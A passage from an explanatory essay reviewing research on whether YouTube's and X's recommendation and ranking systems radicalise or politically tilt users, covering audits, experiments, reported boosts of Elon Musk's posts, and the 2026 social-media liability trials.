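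*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates two claims in this debate. In a *filter bubble*, recommendations resemble what the user already watches. In a *rabbit hole*, they also become more extreme as the user keeps watching. The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips rejected both as explanations of radicalisation. According to *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, they argued that critics had adopted a "Zombie Bite" model, in which a video infects a passive viewer, when YouTube was really supplying videos to people who already held the ideology.

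YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed that watch time from recommendations of such content had fallen by 50 per cent, and watch time from "non-subscribed recommendations" by 70 per cent. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, note that nobody had independently checked either figure against records of what people watched.

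Research on the older system may therefore describe a recommender that no longer exists, and outsiders cannot rebuild it to check. Evidence of little harm in 2020 also doesn't show that the 2016 recommender was harmless. Chen and colleagues add that the people most open to extremist videos may have been radicalised before the change.

### Commenters, browsers and subscribers

The best-known evidence for a pipeline comes from comments. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) analysed 72 million comments on 349 channels. Of these channels, 68 were media channels, and the rest were sorted into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ, the "Alt-lite", which flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the openly white nationalist "Alt-right".

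They then followed commenters from year to year. Of the users they could track who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017, about 12 per cent commented on an Alt-right video in 2018, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40 per cent of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups' videos.

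The comments show that people moved between channels, but not why. Alt-right channels received 21 times as many comments in 2018 as in 2015, so anyone interested in neighbouring subjects had become more likely to come across them. To examine the recommender, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a visitor who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five recommendations at random. The visitor reached an Alt-right channel about 4 per cent of the time when following suggested channels, but only about 0.05 per cent of the time when following suggested videos. The recommendations were from May to July 2019 and were not personalised, and the researchers accept that their work provides "little insight" into why the pathways exist.

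*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used data from a browsing panel, a group of people who let a research company log the web pages they visit. The data covered 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos did not become more common later in a viewing session or in longer sessions, as would be expected if recommendations pulled people towards the far right. Viewers of far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right websites, which suggests that they came to YouTube with a taste for far-right content.

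The panel also found that only 36 per cent of far-right views came straight after another YouTube video, while 41 per cent came from an outside link. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the figures for centrist news were similar, at 32 and 40 per cent. The evidence from people's reading on other sites also assumes that YouTube does not use that browsing to choose its recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) sets out a test of that assumption, in which automated browsers open political news articles on other sites and then return to YouTube's homepage to check whether it has changed.

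The panel recorded only what people watched, but Chen and colleagues also recorded what YouTube recommended. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that saved each YouTube page they opened, including about 18 recommendations beside a typical video. The study used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's, and "extremist" ones, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. Only 6 per cent of participants watched any extremist channel, and 0.6 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on them. Many participants had answered questions about race and sex in 2018, and those with the most hostile attitudes to women watched far more of this material two years later.

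Chen and colleagues also gave the rabbit hole a definition strict enough to count. Each condition below applies in addition to those above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The participant did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
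| The participant subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last two conditions treat a subscription as proof of demand. That is reasonable for most people, but someone who found a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would not count as a case in 2020. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

### Why exposure does not reveal its cause

In the same data, 41 per cent of the recommendations beside an extremist video led to another extremist video. The recommender may have learned from viewers' behaviour that they want such videos, or viewers may be accepting what it keeps offering them. Either process would produce similar records, because viewers' clicks are used to train later recommendations.

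*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of measure. *Associational* measures describe what happens under the current system, such as how often users see a kind of item, while *interventional* measures describe what would happen if somebody changed one part of it. Claims that an algorithm radicalises people are interventional, so associational evidence alone cannot establish them. To test them, a researcher has to change the recommendations while keeping the viewers the same, or change how a viewer chooses while keeping the viewing history the same.

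In a sock-puppet audit, the researcher controls that history. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) trained 100,000 automated browsers, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right. Each browser then recorded its homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row.

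The top homepage recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5 per cent of very-right puppets and a very-left one for 58 per cent of very-left puppets. The trails hardly became more extreme, with the average congenial video for very-right puppets moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. But the share of recommendations from "problematic" channels rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36.1 per cent of puppets received at least one such recommendation. That category is broad, since the lists behind it include socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones.

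These results are much stronger evidence of a filter bubble than of a rabbit hole. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues reported "increasingly radical" recommendations in an earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), but in the published version they found no meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

A sock puppet account that follows every recommendation shows where the recommendations lead, but not whether a person with the same viewing history would have reached more extreme videos by ignoring them.

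### A bot that copies a person

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 real people's viewing histories from a browsing panel, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

For each person, four bots with their own Google accounts first watched the same 60 videos in the same order as the person had. By then YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos in the person's real history. The other three stopped copying and followed fixed rules for 60 videos. One always took the first suggestion in the sidebar, another picked at random from the top 30 sidebar suggestions, and the third picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage. The researchers then calculated

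preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

The scale puts the political centre at 0 and counts anything above 0.16 as far right. Suppose a control bot's videos average 0.15 and those of the bot following the sidebar average 0.06. The method attributes the difference of 0.09 to the person, who chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have served to someone with the same history. A negative difference would mean that the recommender was pushing towards more extreme videos.

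Bots that followed recommendations ended up with more moderate videos than far-right viewers had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news. In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

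This is the strongest evidence for the demand explanation. It shows that passively accepting YouTube's recommendations leads to milder viewing than the users' own choices, but it doesn't show how much extremist material those users would have found without any recommendations. The control bot repeats the choices of somebody who was using YouTube with recommendations switched on. Suppose a sidebar has one extremist video among 20, and a viewer always clicks on it. A bot choosing at random will click on it one time in 20, and the method will attribute nearly all of the difference to the viewer's preference. The viewer did want the video, but might have watched something else if YouTube had not recommended it.

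Bots have no opinions to change, either. If early recommendations had altered a real person's tastes, as in the simulations of user tampering, the altered tastes would appear in the control bot's history, and the study would count them as the person's own preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They think this made little difference but cannot rule out an effect.

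### Changing what people are offered

In four studies run between 2021 and 2024, with 8,883 participants in total, Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations change people's opinions. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos and real recommendations on gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some participants saw three suggestions that agreed with it and one that did not, while others saw two of each. One study instead used a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became steadily more extreme.

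People's choices followed the suggestions. Conservatives given the slanted mix chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, about what random clicking would produce. Participants' opinions barely changed. The first three studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, and nearly all the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. One study found small exceptions, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The increasingly extreme sequence had no more effect than the constant one.

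Because the researchers set the slant themselves, the result does not depend on which version of YouTube's algorithm was running, but it does depend on the length of exposure, which averaged 23 minutes, and on the topics of the videos. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided the topics that worry critics most, such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects over months or years, or in a small group of susceptible people.

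### What each method can see

Chen and colleagues' extension was a form of *data donation*, in which users give their own records to researchers. More often, donors export a file from the platform. This file usually lists what they watched but not the suggestions they passed over, which browsing panels also miss. Both methods depend on consent, and people with something to hide may refuse.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
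|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | What YouTube recommends after a known history | What people would click on, and whether it would change them |
| Browsing panel | What many people watched, and which page they came from | Suggestions they ignored |
| Data donation through an extension | What real people were offered and what they chose | What they would have chosen from a different list |
| Counterfactual bots | How a person's path differs from passive following | The same person's path without a recommender |
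| Experiments with altered suggestions | The effect of suggestions on choices and opinions | Slow effects and rare people |

Researchers have also lost access to functions in YouTube's programming interface that made many of these audits possible, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025).

Audits published in 2026 still use sock puppets, but they do not establish how today's recommender treats extremist videos. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines the French news section with data from the 2022 presidential campaign. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) instead studies the priority that platforms give to colonial content. Its puppets ran on machines in Kyrgyzstan with the browser set to Kyrgyz, and recorded homepages, search results, autoplay and sidebars.

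In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) look instead at the people who make the videos. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs. They then compared the viewing of 52 people who had become markedly more extreme with that of 286 who had not. The videos the first group watched contained 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance. Changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched, although for angry language in the first group, changes in viewing also came before changes in production.

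That order counts against the simple explanation that creators merely respond to audience demand. It does not prove that creators caused the shift, since an election or a court ruling could affect creators first and viewers a little later. The study also does not show a rabbit hole, since anger in the more extreme group's viewing fell by 31 per cent between the first and last quarters of the year.

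### A small average and a few people

Suppose that recommendations push one person in 500 from the middle of Liu and colleagues' opinion scale to its end, a shift of 0.5, and have no effect on anyone else. The average shift would then be 0.001, a twentieth of the smallest effect that their first three studies could reliably detect. Their whole sample would include about 18 such people, spread over several experimental groups, while YouTube's 250 million American users would include 500,000.

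A recommender that made most users slightly more moderate and a few much more extreme could have a moderating effect on average, even though any resulting violence would come from the few. Chen and colleagues found that 1 per cent of participants followed a recommendation to an extremist channel under the strict definition. Among 250 million users, that rate would amount to 2.5 million people, but it is based on roughly a dozen participants, and most of the 2.5 million presumably watched one video and left.

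The studies rule out mass radicalisation over short periods much more firmly than they rule out serious harm to some individuals, though none of this is evidence that the vulnerable few exist in such numbers. Finding them would take a far larger experiment or YouTube's own records. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' method of picking out the heaviest viewers helps, but only 17 of their histories came from the most extreme group.

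### Serving a demand that does harm

Even if viewers seek out extremist videos, YouTube still hosts the channels, suggests their new videos to subscribers and shares advertising revenue with some of their owners. In Chen and colleagues' data, 85 per cent of views of extremist channels came from people who already subscribed to at least one, so a conduct rule against recommending these channels to people who subscribe to none would leave most viewing unchanged. Rules about hosting and payment would affect more of it. If Chandio and Nithyanand are right that production tends to lead, cutting the payments might also reduce the supply.

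One argument against such duties draws on the panel study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, which compares YouTube to a library to which other websites send their readers. Nobody blames a librarian for fetching a lawful book that a reader requested. Removal may also achieve little. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' later paper cites research showing that after the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users consumed about as much conspiratorial content elsewhere. They nevertheless decline to conclude that platforms have no responsibility for reducing the harm.

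The library analogy fails here because a library does not pay authors according to how long people read, or open the next book as soon as the reader finishes one. A system that serves a harmful demand also reflects its designers' choice about which demands to serve. YouTube made that choice openly in 2019, when it reduced recommendations of videos that many people wanted to watch and that broke none of its rules. Because it has shown that it can do this, YouTube can hardly attribute the recommendations it left in place to the audience alone.

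Choosing to serve a demand is certainly not intended harm, however, and to establish that it is a fault, somebody has to show that the videos injure people and that YouTube could reasonably have adopted a better alternative. It is easier to show that YouTube knew of the risk. By 2019 it was responding to public accusations, so it foresaw whatever harm its recommendations still did. It may have foreseen the harm earlier. The first version of Haroon and colleagues' paper refers to a former employee who said that the recommender promoted problematic videos because they were engaging, and that the company rebuffed internal attempts to fix this. That is one person's account, and much weaker evidence than Facebook's memos.

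The 2019 change was also the best test so far of whether YouTube's algorithm or its audience drives the viewing of borderline videos. The company's published figure of 50 per cent counts only viewing that came from recommendations, so it does not show whether people stopped watching these videos or found them through searches, subscriptions and outside links. If total viewing fell by nearly as much as recommended viewing, the recommender had been creating most of the audience, but if the other routes made up the difference, the audience already existed. YouTube presumably tested the change on some users before launching it, and those results would show which happened.

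## Twitter and X: telling the owner's decisions from the optimiser's results

The dispute over YouTube is about how much harm to attribute to the algorithm and how much to the audience, but on Twitter the owner's decisions are another possible cause. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, renamed it X the following July, and later campaigned for Donald Trump on it as its most prominent user. Researchers have found that the platform's ranking favoured the political right both before and after the sale. If an outside audit can tell deliberate favouring from a by-product of engagement ranking on any platform, it should be able to do so on this one.

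### A tilt that came before Musk

When Twitter began ranking its home feed by machine learning in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, the company's own study, used this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts to measure what ranking did to political posts. Their measure was

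amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw a group's posts ÷ share of control users who saw them) − 1

The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. It measured amplification as a percentage, where zero means that ranking made no difference and 100 per cent means that it doubled a group's audience. In the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain and Canada, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to what many critics expected.

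When the researchers looked at politicians individually, the link between amplification and party disappeared. This can happen because a party's politicians may share an audience. Suppose each party has two politicians who reach the same 100 people, and ranking doubles each politician's audience to 200. If the left's two politicians now reach the same 200 people, their party's amplification is 100 per cent. If the right's two reach separate groups of 200, their party reaches 400 people and its amplification is 300 per cent. A party can therefore gain from ranking because its politicians' audiences overlap less, which a manager would be unlikely to order.

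Huszár and colleagues could not say why the right did better. They mention research showing that parties use Twitter in different ways, and leave the mechanism to later work. They expect their figures to be too low, since people in the control group saw posts that ranked-feed users had found and shared. Twitter had also used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the ranking kept changing.

Nobody has shown that Twitter's managers in 2020 wanted to help conservatives. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, many Republican users at the time believed that the company was restricting their reach. The tilt towards conservatives was most probably emergent, but the company had measured it by 2021, so whoever ran the ranking after that could foresee it.

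### Anger, and what readers say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, looked more closely at what the ranking selects. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter would have shown them, while the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

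| Political posts | Newest first | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to a political opponent | 37% | 44% |
| Reader does not want such posts | 16% | 22% |
| Left or far left | 43% | 43% |
| Right or far right | 16% | 23% |

Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after seeing the ranked posts, by 0.17 standard deviations. Across all topics, they liked the ranked posts very slightly more than the newest ones. But they liked the ranked political posts less than the newest political posts, although Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. This preference counts against the demand explanation, if what people say they want is a fair guide to what they want.

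The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the participant most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility, almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side, including those that attacked the participant's own side. Attacks on the participant's opponents remained about as common as before. The engagement ranking had picked half of the small pool of posts, so there were few polite posts from the other side to include.

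These figures suggest how a tilt could arise without anyone ordering it. For left-leaning participants, ranking doubled the right-wing share of political posts from 8 to 16 per cent. If people respond to what annoys them, and most users lean left, a ranking that rewards responses will spread right-wing posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users that supports the first of these conditions. Posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that agreed with those values.

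Outrage cannot be the whole explanation, though, because it should also bring conservatives more left-wing posts. But for the right-leaning participants in Milli and colleagues' study, the share of left-wing posts stayed at 21 per cent. 404 Media (2026), writing about the study of users' values, also reports that X showed more rage bait to Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Switching the ranking on and off

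*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run in the summer of 2023 without X's help, that tested whether the feed changes users' opinions. X let its users choose between a ranked feed, "For You", and a newest-first one, "Following". The researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the newest-first feed beforehand. The experiment therefore measured both the effect of switching the ranking on for people who had avoided it and the effect of switching it off for people who were used to it.

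| Difference from those who kept their old feed, in percentage points | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

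All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching the ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index of all the policy and news questions. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the movement, while Democrats hardly changed.

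The ranked feed raised the conservative share of all posts from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent and the liberal share from 32 to 33 per cent. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a newest-first feed after the ranking is switched off. At the end of the study, the newest-first feeds of people who had been switched to the ranking contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left newest-first. Gauthier and colleagues think this is why switching the ranking off changed nothing, and why the 2020 Facebook experiment, which only took people off the ranking, found no effect on attitudes.

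The explanation fits the data well, but another possibility is that people who had sought out the newest-first feed are easier to influence by this kind of ranking than those who kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the difference, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. The positive findings also come from only about 1,200 people. The absence of an effect in the other direction is harder to attribute to sample size, since that half of the experiment had about 3,760 people.

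This experiment is the best evidence that X's feed influenced political opinions, but it does not show whether anyone intended it to. Gauthier and colleagues say that such effects depend on the owner's preferences, which they did not observe, and the experiment took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump. The ranked feed also contained 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the newest-first feed, a difference that is easily misread as hostility to journalists. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern and attribute it to how often news outlets post. Because they post more often than ordinary accounts, they crowd a newest-first feed, and any ranking would reduce their share.

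### The owner's own posts

The evidence of intervention on behalf of Musk's own account is much more direct. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* describes the night after the Super Bowl in February 2023, when a post by President Biden had drawn nearly 29 million views and a similar one by Musk about 9 million. Musk's deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they did not fix this. About 80 people worked on it, and by Monday afternoon Twitter had deployed code that multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000 and exempted them from the filters that stop one account from flooding the feed. With a factor that large, predictions hardly matter, because even a user whose predicted response to Musk is a hundredth of the usual level would still get his post at the top.

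Platformer relied on anonymous insiders and documents. It also reported that some engineers thought a fault was showing Musk's posts only about half as often as the normal rules implied, which is a possible excuse for boosting them. Correcting such a fault would require a factor of about two, not a thousand. Musk joked about the flood of his posts and promised "adjustments", and by Tuesday the company had lowered the factor. On Friday he called an article about the matter "false and obviously so".

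Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting feeds that fortnight. Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, roughly 8 per cent of everything there, and 151 times in the newest-first ones. That is a gain of 1,236 appearances, compared with 144 for the next most amplified account and 89 for President Biden's official account. Nothing about engagement ranking in general predicts such a gap between first and second place, so the audit supports what the insiders said. The same data may allow a sharper test, comparing feeds from before and after the reported change. Collection began on 11 February and the reported change came on the 13th, but the published table combines all the days.

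The second episode is far less certain. On 13 July 2024, shortly after an attempt to assassinate Trump, Musk endorsed him. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared the change in responses to Musk's posts after mid-July with the change for other prominent political accounts. The last column shows how much more Musk's figures rose than they would have at the other accounts' growth rate.

| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's extra growth |
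|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | 52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | 34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 24% |

The date of the break makes its cause hard to identify, because an assassination attempt and Musk's endorsement of a candidate would have drawn attention to him on any platform, however its feed worked. The abstract quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* describes the break as affecting all the accounts examined, as a surge of political interest would. There is weak evidence that the platform distributed Musk's posts more widely. Likes per view rose by about 46 per cent for the comparison accounts but only about 20 per cent for Musk, so his posts spread further without a matching rise in enthusiasm. News coverage that brought in curious strangers would have the same effect.

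Graham and Andrejevic concede that they cannot be certain without access to the company, which had restricted the data available to researchers. X did not answer a request for comment before their article appeared. They add that, given Musk's earlier conduct, it would be surprising if he were not tilting the platform towards Trump. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the 2023 episode is evidence that he wanted more views, and only weak evidence that he would also adjust the ranking to favour a party.

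Musk can also promote people without changing any code. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that he interacted disproportionately with right-leaning accounts and with more provocative ones, which may have raised their visibility through the ordinary workings of the network. In December 2024 he announced his support for the AfD, a far-right German party, and responses to its leader's posts rose sharply. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) examined the ranked feeds of two accounts and found that Musk appeared more often than anyone else, with two AfD politicians among the top four. Engagement explained part of the over-representation of Germany's political extremes. The rest was due to unknown factors connected with party, which two accounts are too few to identify.

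### Agents that read before they click

Most audits use sock puppets that follow a script, but in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4o, decide what each account did. They wrote 14 personas by combining census data with political types from the Pew Research Center, and ran 80 accounts for each persona on X from 5 to 28 November 2024. For every post, the model used the account's persona to choose whether to like the post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The accounts recorded more than 200,000 posts in total.

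The researchers fixed each persona's politics in advance, whereas studies of real people usually infer politics from online behaviour that the ranking has already influenced. The researchers could also change the age, sex or location given to X without changing the persona's behaviour instructions. On average, these changes made almost no difference to the feed, although individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce.

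Compared with the newest-first feed, the ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left- and right-leaning personas, and reduced left-leaning posts for right-leaning personas. The agents could not reply or repost, so the ranking had little chance to learn from them that quarrels hold attention, though it could have learned this from other users. The baseline also has a weakness, because the agents chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. If those suggestions leaned to one side, both feeds would too, and comparing them would not reveal that part of the bias.

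*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), which ran 120 scripted accounts over six weeks of the same election, avoids this difficulty only for its politically neutral accounts that followed nobody. X still showed them mostly right-leaning political content by default. Without a user history, a ranking presumably relies on what is popular across the platform, so the default could reflect the active users, the owner or both.

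More agents would make such measurements more precise but, as with any audit of outputs alone, would not explain them.

### What the published code shows

Published code seems to offer a way to tell the owner's decisions from the optimiser's results, and X has published more of it than any other large platform. Messing saw no sign that the parts released in 2023 were inauthentic, though much was missing. X left the weights out of the January 2026 release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and also withheld the training data and the trained model. In May, according to xAI's description (2026), the company added a small pre-trained model that outsiders could run. In August it published the ranking weights and the filters, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes,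 and a tool that lets users check whether X has put restrictive labels on their account.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, show what an auditor can do with such material. They rebuilt the ranking published in 2023 and ran it in a simulation based on posts from the 2024 election. In that ranking, a reply counted for 13.5 points, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. The formula adds these up, so enough of one quick reaction can make up for a lack of slower ones. The probabilities below are invented.

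| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful report | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.305 | 0.135 |
| Dubious rumour | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.368 | 0.325 |

In the election data, replies made up 33 per cent of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable sources, and 46 per cent for posts with the same total engagement that linked to reliable sources. Changing the weights in the simulation did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. A threshold that holds back any post with too few predicted replies and quotes reduced the advantage without lowering overall engagement. For example, if the platform halves the score of every post with a reply probability below 0.01, the rumour's score falls to 0.184, well below the report's.

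Li and Gao have identified a way that a ranking formula could favour misinformation even if its designers did not intend it. They have not shown that this happened on X, because they had no access to the company's logs and had to estimate how users would respond. They also assume that replies are thoughtful. Facebook gave comments thirty points on much the same theory, and the result was quarrels, so a reply threshold on X might well reduce rumours but increase insults. X had in any case cut the reply weight to 5 by August 2026.

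Such changes also make an audit of published weights go out of date quickly. Mick, a developer who reads every release, records in his log *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response rose in four steps from 43.2 points in August to 55.7 in December. He also found that a switch controlling a new rule was missing from the public code, so he could not tell whether the rule was in force.

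A boost for one person could be hidden that way, in a private settings file, a label on an account or a choice of training data, and the published ranking code would look the same with or without it. X's new tool would not help, since it shows users information only about their own accounts. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Musk promised to publish the entire codebase and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it. The outside review would be more useful than the published code for detecting favouritism, but the reviewers would need to see the private settings and a dated record of changes, and to return without warning.

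### From an effect to an intention

A finding is stronger evidence of intent the less likely it would have been without intent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner ordered a rightward tilt. If an order would produce a measurable tilt 95 times in 100, but ordinary engagement ranking would produce one 70 times in 100, finding the tilt raises that chance only to 37 per cent. Now suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the owner ordered a boost for his own account, and finds that account far ahead of all others. If this would happen 90 times in 100 with an order and 5 times in 100 without one, the chance rises from 30 to 89 per cent.

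These numbers are made up, but the 2020 results are a good reason to set the second figure for the tilt high. An audit is better at exposing favouritism towards one account than towards a whole party, because ordinary ranking can favour a party in many ways but has very few ways to put one man a thousand appearances ahead of the rest.

Proving a boost does not prove that Musk intended its political effect. If Platformer is right, he intended his posts to reach more people. He must have known that this would also spread his political opinions, so by February 2023 he at least foresaw that effect. He intended it only if he wanted the reach in order to change people's politics, and the Super Bowl story suggests that his motive was wounded pride. A political purpose would be much easier to believe in July 2024, when he was spending heavily on Trump's campaign, but the boost at that time is unproven.

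Twitter's users also changed. Safak and Sridhar (2022), in *Elon Musk's Twitter Takeover*, counted the followers of American politicians from the day Twitter accepted Musk's offer in April 2022 until early November. Republicans gained 12 per cent and Democrats 3 per cent, and Musk controlled the company for only the last days of that period. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that engagement with contentious accounts rose after the sale, and attributed this to sympathetic users who joined or became more active because Musk had promised looser moderation. Neither study can rule out a change in the algorithm. But a ranking model trained on more conservative users will learn to predict more clicks on conservative posts, even if nobody changes its code.

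| Possible cause of a tilt | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's instruction | The reported boost of 2023 and Musk's lead over all other accounts | Records of changes, with the reasons given; scoring identical posts under different authors' names |
| Engagement | The tilt of 2020; the selection of angry posts | Whether the tilt disappears among posts with equal predicted responses |
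| Changed users | Republican politicians' faster growth in followers during 2022 | Applying the same ranking to the users of 2022 and of today |
| Changed creators | Parties' different strategies; politicians' habit of copying what works | Applying the same ranking to old and new posts |

X could run most of these tests in an afternoon if it has kept its old models. It could rank the posts and users of early 2022 with today's system to measure the effect of changes to the software, then rank today's posts and users with the early 2022 system to see how much changes in users and their posts matter. If the company still has a control group like the one from 2016, it could also repeat the calculation by Huszár and colleagues to see whether the right's advantage has grown since the sale. The existing studies cannot show this because one measured the audience for legislators' posts in 2020, while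 the others measured the mix of posts in volunteers' and agents' feeds since 2023.

A larger tilt in today's software would not show what part the owner played in it, because the model may have learned the tilt from the new users. Only the records of who changed what, and why, could settle the owner's role. An outside auditor cannot demand those records, but a court or a regulator such as the European Commission can.

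## The 2026 trials over Instagram and YouTube: liability for what a company knew

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, and a Santa Fe jury found against Meta. Both juries had heard evidence from inside the companies. The two cases are the best test so far of fault-based accountability for harm to young users, because both depended partly on what a company knew or should have known. Neither court ordered a platform to change how it ranks posts.

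### A claim about scrolling

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known in court as K.G.M., was a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) describes her claim as covering anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

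K.G.M. claimed *negligence*, which means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable company would take. She also claimed *negligent failure to warn*, which means not telling users about a danger that the company knew of or should have known of. A plaintiff can win on either claim without showing that anyone meant to harm her.

Her lawyers blamed the platforms' features rather than any particular post. According to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*, they attacked endless feeds, videos that play automatically, and recommendation systems that keep choosing material to hold attention. They chose these targets because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post.

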